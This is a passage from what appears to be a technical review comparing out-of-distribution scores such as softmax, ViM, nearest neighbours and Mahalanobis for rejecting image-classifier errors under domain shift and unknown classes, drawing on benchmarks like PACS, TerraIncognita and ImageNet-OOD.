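Switching from softmax to nearest neighbours loses about 140 right answers on each of PACS and TerraIncognita. It stops 39 more wrong answers on PACS and 338 more on TerraIncognita. If every abstention takes the same amount of human work, the switch is worthwhile on PACS only when a wrong answer is at least 4.6 times as bad as an abstention. On TerraIncognita, it is worthwhile from about 1.4 times, but above about 4.8 times, sending every picture from the new camera site to a person would be better still.

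The TerraIncognita results change fairly little with other base accuracies. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists 46.1% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in an established benchmark and 49.0% in a fresh run. With either number, nearest neighbours keep a little over 60% of the right answers and softmax about 92%. Accuracy also varies between sites, from 35.7% at L46 to 56.9% at L43 in the benchmark figures, so a project that moved its camera could get accuracy well above or below the average.

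SVIRO is the clearest example of a score rejecting images for no benefit. No score's ID-gain interval extends above zero there, which suggests that ordinary accuracy is already close to 100%. A typical new car interior lowers accuracy by only a few points. At the median, softmax and nearest neighbours both removed practically all of those mistakes, but softmax accepted 60% of the images while nearest neighbours accepted 28%. ViM accepted 19%.

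The intervals give one reason to prefer the feature-space scores even there. ViM's ID-gain is 0 at both ends of its interval, while softmax's falls as low as −10 and max-logit's as low as −19. A car maker might leave four images in five unanswered to avoid such losses, but only if it was very worried about the worst new interior.

### How much of the gain comes from answering less often

The comparisons so far use the 95% threshold, at which the scores accept different shares of the new domain. A bigger gain may therefore come from a better ranking or just from accepting fewer images.

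Müller and colleagues compared three of the scores (ViM, max-logit and the Gaussian mixture) by plotting accuracy against coverage for every PACS and TerraIncognita domain, averaged over the nine classifiers. The Gaussian mixture was clearly worse than the other two. Max-logit was slightly better than ViM on PACS, and neither was clearly better on TerraIncognita. They conclude that ViM and max-logit offer a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage in all the cases they plotted.

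On TerraIncognita, ViM gained 28 points and max-logit only 5, yet at equal coverage the two are about equally accurate. Max-logit ranks the pictures from a new site about as well as ViM does, but the threshold that suits ordinary images is much too lenient there. Raising it until max-logit accepts about 41% of the pictures should bring its accuracy roughly level with ViM's.

Max-logit is still at a real disadvantage when users must set the threshold in advance, and ViM's threshold is a much safer choice in that case. Most of ViM's advantage should disappear once users can adjust max-logit's coverage with unlabelled images from the new site. However, choosing a sensible coverage requires some idea of the classifier's accuracy at that site, which usually means labelling a few hundred images.

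These averaged curves leave out nearest neighbours, so the largest gain in the study, 32 points against 4 for softmax, has no published check at equal coverage. The closest evidence is a pair of plots for the ordinary ResNet, one on PACS cartoons and one on site L38 of TerraIncognita. In both, ViM and nearest neighbours reached about the classifier's ordinary accuracy at the 95% threshold, while max-logit kept far more images and was less accurate. Nearest neighbours probably don't rank images far better than ViM, since the two methods have similar results on most of the datasets, but testing this would take little effort and should be done.

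Müller and colleagues also tried thresholds near 95% and found that the comparison between scores changed little. This is useful for someone deciding between 93% and 97%, but it doesn't separate ranking from strictness, because each score's threshold still came from ordinary images.

An appendix reports how the scores treat images that the classifier labels correctly in the new domain. Ideally, a score would treat these like ordinary images, but ViM and nearest neighbours rejected many of them. So these scores partly detect the new domain itself, and they catch mistakes partly because mistakes are common there. This works well at a camera site where half the classifier's labels are wrong, but in a car interior where 97% are right, it mostly rejects correct labels.

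### Where every score fails

On some domains none of the nine scores was much use, for example on LabelMe (one of the photo collections in VLCS) and quickdraw (the doodles in DomainNet).

For DomainNet, the low end of the ID-gain interval is between −50 and −53 points for every score, so in the worst experiments the classifier was about 50 points less accurate on accepted images than on ordinary ones. The high end of the OOD-gain interval is 7 points or less. Quickdraw, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's network reached only 12.8% accuracy, is the obvious source of these bad results.

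The scores accepted most doodles, so they did not keep a system safe by rejecting nearly all of them. The coverage interval for nearest neighbours on DomainNet starts at 70%, so about one experiment in twenty fell below that. One experiment in six was on quickdraw. Even if all the low-coverage experiments were on quickdraw, nearest neighbours must have accepted at least 70% of the doodles in about seven quickdraw experiments out of ten. Softmax must have accepted at least 77% equally often.

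It is odd that the network's scores mark doodles as familiar when it cannot classify them. *RADAR* (2026) may help explain this, although it studied other networks. It measured how far apart the domains lie in the first-layer features of CLIP and DINOv3, which was pretrained on images without labels. Most pairs of DomainNet domains were about as far apart as clean ImageNet photographs and mildly corrupted ones. The exceptions were quickdraw against paintings and quickdraw against photographs, which were about as far apart as clean photographs and ones with medium to severe corruption.

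Quickdraw against sketches was not among the exceptions. When quickdraw is the held-out domain, the training data include sketches. The doodles may well be close to these sketches, and a score that compares an image with the nearest training data would then accept them. If so, adding more domains to the training set could make detection worse on some new domains, because more unusual images would resemble something in it. This is only a guess, since the first-layer distances are not direct evidence about the last-layer features that the scores used.

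LabelMe is a milder case. For every score, the low end of the ID-gain interval on VLCS is −27 or −28 points, and the OOD-gain interval never goes above 5. The new domain and all the training domains consist of ordinary photographs. When an image closely resembles the training photographs, the model can still mislabel it, and neither its logits nor its features then indicate that it should be rejected.

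The VLCS intervals also reach an ID-gain of about +14, so in some experiments the accepted images were easier than ordinary ones. Since rejecting images added at most 5 points, at least one of the photo collections must have been easier than the training domains before any score was applied. A median that pools such a collection with LabelMe is not representative of either.

### Mahalanobis, mixtures and PCA

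Mahalanobis, the Gaussian mixture and PCA reconstruction performed worst, and the share of images they rejected doesn't explain why. On PACS, Mahalanobis and max-logit both accepted 80% of the shifted images, but rejection raised accuracy by only 1 point with Mahalanobis, compared with 9 points with max-logit. With Mahalanobis, accuracy also rose by 1 point on OfficeHome but fell by 1 point on DomainNet, which is slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

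| Score | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 2 / 76% | 0 / 92% | 0 / 85% | 7 / 56% | −1 / 93% | 3 / 20% |
| PCA reconstruction | 1 / 78% | 0 / 93% | 0 / 88% | 1 / 87% | −1 / 92% | 0 / 87% |

As before, each cell gives OOD-gain and coverage. The mixture did no better than Mahalanobis overall, even though it can fit several clusters per class. This is weak evidence against the idea that Mahalanobis does poorly because photographs and cartoons form separate clusters, since a mixture should fix that problem. But a mixture has many more parameters to estimate, and a poor fit could hide the benefit.

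The results on TerraIncognita were erratic. Mahalanobis gained a median of 5 points, but its interval ran from −1 to 38, and coverage ranged from 7% to 94%. In some experiments it did about as well as nearest neighbours, and in others it gave no improvement. Such an unstable score is hard to use even if its best results are good, because nobody can tell in advance whether it will work on their classifier.

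These results don't settle how well Mahalanobis distance can work, because the 2023 study used the original method. Two years later, Müller and Hein showed that dividing each feature vector by its length can fix the method on networks where it fails badly. PCA reconstruction is harder to defend. On TerraIncognita, it gained 1 point and energy alone gained 5, while ViM, which adds the energy score to nearly the same measurement PCA uses, gained 28. The combination evidently works better than either part, though the way ViM chooses its directions may also matter.

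### Adding unknown classes

The results so far cover only images of classes the classifier knows. Müller and colleagues also ran an open-world test, in which some of the shifted images show classes absent from training. They added their matched sets of unknown images to the 16 domains of PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, raised the share of unknown images from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and measured how OOD-gain changed.

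Adding images of unknown classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly, lowers the starting accuracy and leaves more to gain, but OOD-gain rises only if the score rejects these images more readily than those of known classes. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 80% of a domain's images, and a score accepts 70% of them with an accuracy of 90%, a gain of 10 points. If unknown classes then make up a quarter of the test set, accuracy without rejection falls to 60%. If the score also accepts 70% of the unknown images, accuracy on accepted images is 67.5% and the gain shrinks to 7.5 points. If it accepts only 20% of them, accuracy is about 82% and the gain grows to 22 points.

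OOD-gain rose most for ViM, and less for softmax and max-logit. To test whether this held across classifiers, Müller and colleagues fitted a hierarchical linear regression that predicted OOD-gain from the score, the classifier, the share of unknown images and the interactions between them. They treated the dataset and the held-out domain as random factors to account for the many experiments that share the same images.

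Overall, gains increased with the share of unknown images and were higher for ViM and nearest neighbours. The only significant interaction was that ViM's gain increased fastest as unknown images were added. Nearest neighbours showed the same trend, but their results varied too much for it to be significant. No effect involving the classifier was significant.

This is the study's best evidence for ViM, and it fits ViM's design, which adds a measure of how unfamiliar an image's features are to the energy score. The evidence is weaker for two reasons. First, ViM again has the stricter threshold on some of these datasets, and a stricter threshold often improves the ratio of known to unknown images accepted, regardless of which score is used. Second, the unknown animals for TerraIncognita were ordinary photographs, which a feature-space score could reject based on the style of the image alone.

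Later work has changed the training instead. *MADOD* (2024) trains a network specifically to detect unknown classes in unseen domains, and reports the best AUROC on all three datasets it tested (PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita). Among its baselines, methods designed for unknown classes in new domains did not consistently beat ordinary domain-generalisation methods. This agrees with the 2023 finding that the choice of training method made no reliable difference, though MADOD is an exception if its advantage holds up.

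### No benefit from training for new domains

One might expect the six specially trained classifiers to do better on the images that a score accepts. Their training is supposed to produce features that stay the same across domains, and a distance in such a feature space ought to ignore style and respond to content. Müller and colleagues found no such advantage. None of the special methods was consistently and significantly more accurate on accepted images than the ordinarily trained ResNet, and the same was true when the classifiers answered every image. (VREx failed to converge on DomainNet with the settings they used, so it had no fair test there.)

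A non-significant difference can also mean that the experiment was too noisy to detect a real one, and training results on these datasets are noisy. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* compares ordinary training with CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across the training domains. On TerraIncognita, CORAL leads by 47.6% to 46.1% in the published benchmark figures but trails by 41.6% to 49.0% in the paper's own runs. With this much noise, a real advantage of two or three points would be easy to miss.

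Newer evidence also suggests that training designed for new domains can sometimes help. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied networks pretrained on web-scale data and found that such training beat ordinary training by up to 10% on images that the pretrained network did not already match well with their class names. TerraIncognita remained hard even for these networks. Their tests didn't let the classifier abstain, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold on accepted images.

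There is no good reason to expect a post-hoc score to work better with a specially trained classifier, so an ordinarily trained one is a sensible starting point for someone choosing a system today.

### A threshold meant to restore ordinary accuracy

A user may care more about how often the system's answers are right than about how many ordinary images it answers. For this case, Müller and colleagues tried their other threshold, which accepts an image only if the estimated chance of misclassifying it is no higher than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

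The network that maps scores to error can only predict more errors as images get less familiar. The order of the images therefore stays the same, so the procedure amounts to picking a different threshold for the same score. This restriction also keeps the predictions sensible for scores outside the training range, where an unrestricted network might predict anything.

ViM had low coverage, but the accepted images reached ordinary accuracy in most cases. Max-logit had higher coverage, but accuracy often fell short, including on TerraIncognita. In a few domains, accuracy was well below the target, and Müller and colleagues describe the approach as tentative.

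They take the difference between the two scores as a sign that the logits don't contain enough information to set a suitable threshold. Their curves don't readily support the same conclusion about ranking, because max-logit ranks images about as well as ViM at equal coverage. Ordinary images don't show where on the max-logit scale mistakes begin at a new site. An overconfident classifier gives a wrong label there the same score as a correct label at the training site.

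A stricter statistical method wouldn't remove this problem. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, picked thresholds that guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate among accepted images stays below a target. The guarantee held on clean CIFAR-10 images. With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities accepted 84.8% of test images with a 2.05% error rate. But the guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the labelled ones, and images from a new domain don't.

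Gogulapati also tested combining several scores, which Müller and colleagues had proposed as future work. A combination of softmax and entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 92.4%. Adding a distance in feature space lowered this to 88.1%, and the distance alone reached only 82.2%. This simple distance was measured to the average of the predicted class without a covariance matrix, and the results come from one training run. They show that adding a feature-space score can make a system worse on ordinary images, even when a fitted model sets the score's weight. The test included no shifted images, so it doesn't show whether combinations also fail on new domains, where distances have more to contribute.

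### The age of the results

Müller and colleagues released the study in March 2023 and published it in a journal that June. As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated it on newer networks with the same scores and six datasets. The results above therefore cover ResNets and transformers of that time, with the scores then available.

The closest later comparison is by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who tested many scores on newer networks but not on these datasets. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), which has the same lead author as the original study, uses nearest neighbours differently, comparing a summary of a whole set of images with the training data. This can reveal a new environment even when no single image is unusual enough to do so. The method would suit a camera trap, where hundreds of pictures come from the same place, but the operator would learn only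 that the site is new, not which labels are wrong.

Simply repeating the comparison with today's pretrained networks would also give results that are hard to interpret, because the standard held-out domains may not be new to networks like CLIP, as *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues. TerraIncognita would probably be the most informative of the six datasets to repeat, since it produced the largest differences between scores in 2023 and is still difficult for newer networks.

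## Telling a new domain from a new class

On held-out domains, ViM and nearest neighbours partly detected the new domain itself, but Müller and colleagues' tests couldn't show how much. To measure this, researchers have to change the domain and the class separately and compare how much each change affects the score.

### Known and new classes, photographed and sketched

Hsu and colleagues ran such an experiment on DomainNet in 2020. They divided its 345 classes into split A (173) and split B (172), and trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from only split A. The network reached 73.6% accuracy on ordinary images. Photographs from split B show new classes in a familiar style, sketches from split A show known classes in a new style, and sketches from split B are new in both ways.

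Hsu and colleagues compared the softmax score with Mahalanobis and with ODIN, a modified softmax score. ODIN divides the logits by a high temperature, here 1,000. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Earlier work had tuned the size of this change on out-of-distribution images, but Hsu and colleagues used only in-distribution validation images. Their Mahalanobis score is a variant of Lee and colleagues' full version, not the last-layer one.

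Each cell gives the AUROC against ordinary split A photographs, then the share of images rejected at the 95% threshold.

| Images | What is new | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, split B | class | 75.1 / 15% | 69.9 / 15% | 53.6 / 5% |
| Sketches, split A | style | 75.5 / 20% | 80.7 / 31% | 59.5 / 7% |
| Sketches, split B | both | 81.8 / 25% | 85.7 / 37% | 60.4 / 8% |
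| Quickdraw doodles, split A | style | 78.8 / 21% | 96.4 / 80% | 67.4 / 3% |
| Quickdraw doodles, split B | both | 80.5 / 22% | 96.9 / 84% | 66.1 / 2% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that new classes are harder to detect than new domains, and that images with both changes are the easiest to detect. ODIN's AUROC is almost 11 points higher on sketches of known classes than on photographs of new classes. For softmax the two AUROCs are nearly equal, although it rejects somewhat more of the sketches at the 95% threshold.

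ODIN's behaviour is backwards if the goal is to detect new classes, because it rejects twice as many sketches of known classes as photographs of new ones. It also rejects four out of five doodles of known classes. Rejecting the doodles may still make sense if the goal is to catch images the classifier would mislabel, since even Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's network, which had trained on five other styles, mislabelled most of them.

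Mahalanobis did little better than chance on new classes, but its AUROC on random noise was 99.8%. Hsu and colleagues also used older test sets that include such noise, which makes this kind of score look better. At the 95% threshold, which rejects 5% of ordinary photographs by design, Mahalanobis rejected only 3% of the split A doodles.

Hsu and colleagues' own method, which retrains the network and slightly reduces its accuracy, had the same bias as ODIN. It scored 84.5% on sketches of known classes but 69.8% on photographs of new classes, where plain softmax did better.

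### Predicting errors from a batch of images

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, dispute the general ranking of difficulty, which in their experiments depended on how close the new classes and domains were to the old ones. This seems right, since a slight blur must be harder to detect than an object from an unrelated class. But their results agree with Hsu and colleagues' on one point. When they trained networks on some dog breeds or kinds of food and tested them on others, ODIN was worse than softmax at detecting the new classes, and Mahalanobis was worse still.

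For domain shift they asked a more practical question, which was how many labels the classifier would get wrong on a batch of images from a changed source. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Damage labelled images in several known ways (noise, blur and so on), and record the average score and the error rate for each kind and strength of damage.
2. Fit a small network that predicts the error rate from the average score.
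3. Apply it to batches with other kinds of damage, using no labels.

On ImageNet, the predictions based on softmax were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for ODIN and 15.1 for Mahalanobis. A score based on the angle between an image's features and each class's weights had the lowest average error, at 3.8 points, but it requires a different last layer and so isn't post-hoc.

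They also trained a second classifier to tell the new images from the old ones and used its success as the measure of shift. This measures the difference between the two sets directly, but its predictions were off by 11.0 points. An image can be obviously damaged and still easy to label, so a method that detects damage better won't necessarily detect mistakes better. Techapanurak and Okatani attribute the Mahalanobis method's poor result to the same problem, because it can flag an image as an anomaly when the network labels it correctly.

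Mahalanobis did better in a second test, where a network fine-tuned on Amazon's product pictures had to label similar objects photographed with a webcam or a digital SLR. The Mahalanobis predictions of the network's error rate were off by 7.9 points, compared with 10.6 for softmax. Techapanurak and Okatani attributed this to coincidence, because the Mahalanobis scores varied widely between batches with similar error rates. When they trained the network from scratch, Mahalanobis was off by 18.8 points and softmax by 12.1.

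This procedure would suit a camera whose lens slowly gets dirty. An operator could use it to see that accuracy had fallen, but not to decide which images to reject.

### New classes without a new source

Most collections of unknown images come from a different source than the training images. A score could therefore reject them because of how they were photographed or collected, even if it cannot detect a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* aims to remove this difference by taking its test images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes and was produced by the same procedure.

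The researchers first removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower term, since a broader term like "frozen dessert" includes pictures of ice cream, a known class. They then removed all living things because the label hierarchy is unreliable for them. For example, it doesn't list cattle as herbivores. They also removed classes that the network might reasonably treat as part of a known category. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an unusual animal rather than a new class.

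Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight, which excluded violas because they look like violins. They spent another six hours checking individual images. After both steps, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. Because of this careful selection, the set contains no animals or plants, so it can't be used to test how a wildlife classifier would handle a new species.

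They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Two are new here. ASH removes a large part of the network's activations before computing a score, and max-cosine uses the angle between the features and each class's weights. The detector should always reject images of new classes, and the columns show which images of known classes they are compared with. The first number in each cell is the AUROC when the detector should accept every image of a known class. The second is the AUROC when it should accept only those the network labels correctly.

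| Score | Ordinary photographs | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 / 86.9 | 55.5 / 80.8 | 48.0 / 76.1 | 46.4 / 76.8 |
| Max-logit | 80.5 / 84.1 | 52.3 / 76.9 | 40.4 / 68.9 | 41.0 / 72.6 |
| Energy | 79.9 / 83.1 | 51.5 / 75.5 | 38.9 / 66.4 | 39.9 / 70.9 |
| Max-cosine | 80.7 / 84.8 | 55.4 / 73.5 | 36.3 / 71.5 | 38.0 / 72.6 |
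| ASH | 79.5 / 81.0 | 51.5 / 67.7 | 46.2 / 71.7 | 41.8 / 70.4 |
| ReAct | 63.4 / 65.7 | 41.4 / 60.2 | 35.0 / 47.9 | 36.9 / 55.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 / 65.9 | 43.6 / 57.1 | 37.8 / 58.4 | 30.7 / 51.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 / 55.0 | 39.7 / 51.9 | 36.9 / 52.7 | 26.3 / 47.2 |
| ViM | 79.8 / 82.5 | 46.4 / 70.7 | 35.9 / 67.1 | 31.8 / 64.7 |

ViM's AUROC of 35.9% on renditions is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When a random cartoon or painting of a known class is paired with a random photograph of a new class, the photograph is scored as more familiar 64.1% of the time. A threshold loose enough to accept most of the renditions will therefore usually accept even more of the unknown objects.

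Much of the information in the ranking is about style. Reversing the sign of ViM's score would raise its AUROC on renditions to 64.1% but lower it on ordinary photographs from 79.8% to 20.2%.

The second numbers show that part of the problem is that the networks mislabel many of the renditions. When those count as images to reject, ViM rises from 35.9% to 67.1% and softmax from 48.0% to 76.1%. Nearest neighbours rise only to 52.7%, so they are still nearly useless for this purpose. Softmax is first in every column on this measure, 2 to 4.5 points ahead of the next best score.

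Nearest-neighbour scoring did far better than this at Müller and colleagues' new camera sites, but a strict 95% threshold helped it there, and the networks had to learn only ten classes instead of 1,000.

### Distance, zooming and untrained networks

Renditions might get low scores because they are further from the training images than the new-class photographs are. To check this, the researchers measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet picture, using the features of a separate network pretrained without labels. They then sorted the renditions and the new-class photographs by this distance into 100 groups each. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily, and the difference was statistically significant. Distance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't rule out that the network mislabelled more of the renditions.

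One example compares a photograph of an ostrich with a zoomed-in version. The network still labelled the zoomed version correctly and gave it a softmax score of 98%, which was higher than the scores of 95.3% of the new-class images. ViM and ReAct ranked the original photograph above 99% of the new-class images but the zoomed version above only about 61%. With energy, the percentage fell less, to 83.7%.

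They also computed seven of the scores on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so no image should score as more familiar than another, and AUROC should be about 50%. It was close to 50% for the new-class photographs. But blurry images scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so simple properties of an image can change a score even without training.

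This doesn't explain the results for renditions, however. Untrained networks tended to score renditions as familiar, while trained networks tended to score them as unfamiliar, so the low scores must come from something the networks learn.

### Why max-logit's small lead may not help

On ordinary photographs, max-logit beats softmax by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but trails it by 2.8 points at catching wrong answers. This seems odd at first, because both tasks count new-class images as ones to reject.

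In this comparison, softmax and max-logit rank the new-class photographs almost identically. Softmax gives slightly higher ranks to ImageNet photographs that the network labels correctly, while max-logit gives higher ranks to those the network mislabels. Max-logit's lead therefore comes from accepting known objects that the network gets wrong.

*ImageNet-OOD* treats this as a defect. It is one if the goal is to detect wrong answers, but it is an improvement if the goal is to detect new classes, and it is close to what max-logit was designed to do for dogs that are hard to label.

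The larger gains from newer scores may also depend on the source of the unknown images. On OpenImage-O, a set of unknowns from a different photo collection, ViM was 4.3 points better than softmax and ASH was 5.5 points better. On the new set, ViM was no better than softmax and ASH was 0.3 points worse. The researchers suspect that the newer scores had benefited from hidden differences between the collections. This is plausible, but the two sets also contain different classes, so a firm test would need pictures of the same unknown objects from both sources.

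### The same behaviour under the opposite target

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also separated the two kinds of shift, but they counted shifted images as ones to flag. Their ResNet-50 gave these AUROCs:

| Images to reject | Softmax | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, easier set | 80.2 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| New classes, harder set | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
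| Renditions | 80.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Damaged images | 64.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

On renditions, energy beats softmax by 6.5 points in Wang, Vaze and Han's experiments but loses by 9.1 in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. Both results arise because energy ranks renditions lower, relative to other images, than softmax does. This improves its results when the detector should flag renditions and worsens them when it should accept them. In both studies, energy and max-logit barely improve on softmax for new classes. Yet Wang, Vaze and Han recommend max-logit and energy, while the ImageNet-OOD paper questions whether such scores have any practical advantage over softmax.

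Wang, Vaze and Han think max-logit and energy do well because these scores depend on the length of the feature vector, which tends to be shorter for unfamiliar images. Shorter features generally mean smaller logits, so there is some basis for the earlier concern that a change of style could reduce the energy score's coverage.

The advantage doesn't hold for every change of domain. In a test that pasted birds of known species into new backgrounds, energy was 0.8 points better than softmax on one set of images and 0.7 points worse on another.

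### Accepting ordinary and shifted images together

A deployed system meant to detect new classes has to accept both ordinary and shifted images using a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues test this in the full-spectrum part of OpenOOD v1.5, where the images to accept include ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. For a ResNet-50 and the harder unknown classes, adding the shifted images lowered softmax's AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most other methods also lost more than 10 points.

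The size of the fall depends on the mixture, which contains 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones. The AUROC of a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts, so the value for the shifted images alone can be worked out:

60.8 = 0.474 × 76.0 + 0.526 × x, which gives x ≈ 47

Softmax therefore can't distinguish shifted images of known classes from images of new classes, which is consistent with the 48.0% on renditions above. With the same scoring method, the fall would have been smaller on a benchmark with fewer shifted images.

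With easier unknowns, such as close-up textures, the same calculation gives softmax about 61%. Two scores that the ImageNet-OOD experiments didn't include do much better. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, reaches about 77%, and SHE, which compares an image's features with those of the training images in each class, reaches about 76%. On the harder unknowns, both are close to chance, at about 53% and 50%.

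Zhang and colleagues also want a detector to accept shifted images, since a person would still call a blurry dog a dog. But the classifier's accuracy was 54.4% on the mixed group and 76.2% on ordinary photographs, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. A perfect new-class detector would accept all the shifted images, and the classifier would mislabel about two in three of them. The case for accepting shifted images is stronger when the classifier can label the new styles accurately.

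Changes to training helped somewhat. MOS, which trains the network to use broad groups of classes as well as single ones, had the smallest fall, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result on the harder unknowns was 69.7%, from SHE on a network trained with AugMix, which adds altered copies of the training images. AugMix also raised accuracy on the mixed group by three points.

ReAct is slightly better than softmax on Zhang and colleagues' harder unknowns when the shifted images are excluded, but 16 points worse in the ImageNet-OOD results. The most likely reason is that the networks differed. Zhang and colleagues used a single ResNet-50 for their main comparison and found that ReAct got much worse on transformers, while the ImageNet-OOD figure is an average over 13 convolutional networks.

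### Shifts by degree

All these tests treat each class as either known or new, but some cases are hard to place. For example, ImageNet has a class called "African elephant", and the larger collection has a separate label for "African bush elephant". Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They suggest measuring how far each image has shifted instead of deciding whether it counts as known or new.

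The method starts from CLIP's features, which place images and written descriptions in the same space. It uses descriptions that change only the object or only the style to learn how to split the feature vector into a content part and an appearance part. Each part gives a distance to the closest ImageNet images, and the two distances sort ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each kind of shift. The content part alone classifies ImageNet with 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% for the full features. The appearance part still carries some class information, with 7.3% accuracy when guessing would give 0.1%.

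For most scores on a ResNet-50, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest content shift to the largest. The table shows how many points AUROC changed per level, first on ImageNet-21K and then on computer-generated images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass.

| Score | Content, ImageNet-21K | Appearance, ImageNet-21K | Content, generated | Appearance, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
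| Softmax | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |

On ImageNet-21K, greater changes in appearance made the images harder to detect. The data explain most of the apparent conflict with the ImageNet-OOD results, because ImageNet-21K consists largely of ordinary photographs and its appearance shifts are fairly mild. Long and colleagues suggest that a mild shift mainly makes the object harder to recognise as new, whereas a papercut is so distinctive that the style itself triggers detection. Their results for generated images fit this explanation, especially for nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis.

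The target also differs, because every group of images in this test counts as out-of-distribution, even the African bush elephants. No score can therefore lose points for rejecting a known class in a new style. The table also doesn't show that content matters more than appearance in general, because one level of content shift isn't equivalent to one level of appearance shift. Networks can often tell generated images from photographs whatever their style, which may have made the results on the second set less clear.

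### Lighting and camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, studied a more everyday change than drawings or papercuts. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again with the lights on or off and with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images. An EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, labelled 88.1% of the originals correctly but only 58.1% of the test photographs taken with manual settings.

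The researchers then compared five scores under the wrong-answer target. Across 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings, the average softmax and ODIN scores rose and fell with accuracy, as they should. ReAct, ASH and ViM followed accuracy less closely. ViM's scores even rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so some of the pictures that the classifier most often got wrong scored as familiar. On five sets of unseen classes, however, ViM performed best.

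A possible reason is that very dark or washed-out pictures barely activate the network. Their feature vectors would then be short, so the residual that ViM penalises would be small, much as short vectors made Mahalanobis miss plain-coloured images. Baek and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would fit with ViM's good results at new camera-trap sites, because a new site adds unfamiliar scenery instead of removing detail as a bad exposure does.

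Adjusting the camera raised accuracy more than any out-of-distribution score could. The network classified 83.8% of the images correctly with the best manual settings, compared with 51.4% with automatic exposure. Rejecting images could also have raised accuracy on those that remained, but it would have left the rejected ones unclassified. One limitation is that photographs of a screen don't capture how light falls on real objects.

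### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that better scores will not solve this problem. They objected that logit scores measure doubt about the label, not about the image's origin, and that feature-space scores measure only how far an image's features are from the training features. A new class's features can be close to those of a known class. When they trained a network on cats, aeroplanes and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

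Li and colleagues also looked for the limits of feature-space scores on four ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unknown images, using labelled examples of both. Real detectors don't have labelled unknowns, but even with them the classifier made many mistakes on the harder unknowns. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, though a more flexible classifier, also trained on labelled unknowns, might remove some of them.

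Second, they computed Mahalanobis using only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular set of unknowns from the known images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with one of the transformers, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. Choosing which directions to keep therefore requires examples of the unknowns.

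These scores may be useful without being perfect. Long and colleagues found that most of them do much better as the content becomes less familiar, so the failures are concentrated among unknowns that resemble known classes. That makes the scores reasonable for filtering out obviously irrelevant pictures. They don't help much with safety, because they don't flag a dog that looks like a cat to the network.

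The reply is stronger when the goal is to detect wrong answers. The score should then measure something close to the network's uncertainty about its label, which softmax measures most directly. Softmax was the best of the nine scores at catching wrong answers in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. It still fails when the network gives a wrong label with high confidence, as often happened at new camera sites.

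Training on several domains may also help identify the directions in which style moves an image's features without changing its label, for example through the differences between photographed, painted and cartoon elephants. A score could then give those directions less weight, as Mahalanobis distance already does to some extent. This would work on sketches only if sketching moves the features in similar directions, and it would miss any new class that differs from the known ones mainly in those directions.

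## Catching wrong answers when clean and shifted images are mixed

When a wildlife project adds two new camera sites, the pictures from old and new sites arrive together. Some show species that the classifier never learned, and the system has to apply one threshold to every picture. According to Liang, Peng and Sun, it can mislabel an ordinary image, mislabel a known class in a new domain, or put a known label on an unknown class. All three errors give the user a wrong answer, but researchers have mostly measured them separately, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still criticises this practice.

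### The best possible order

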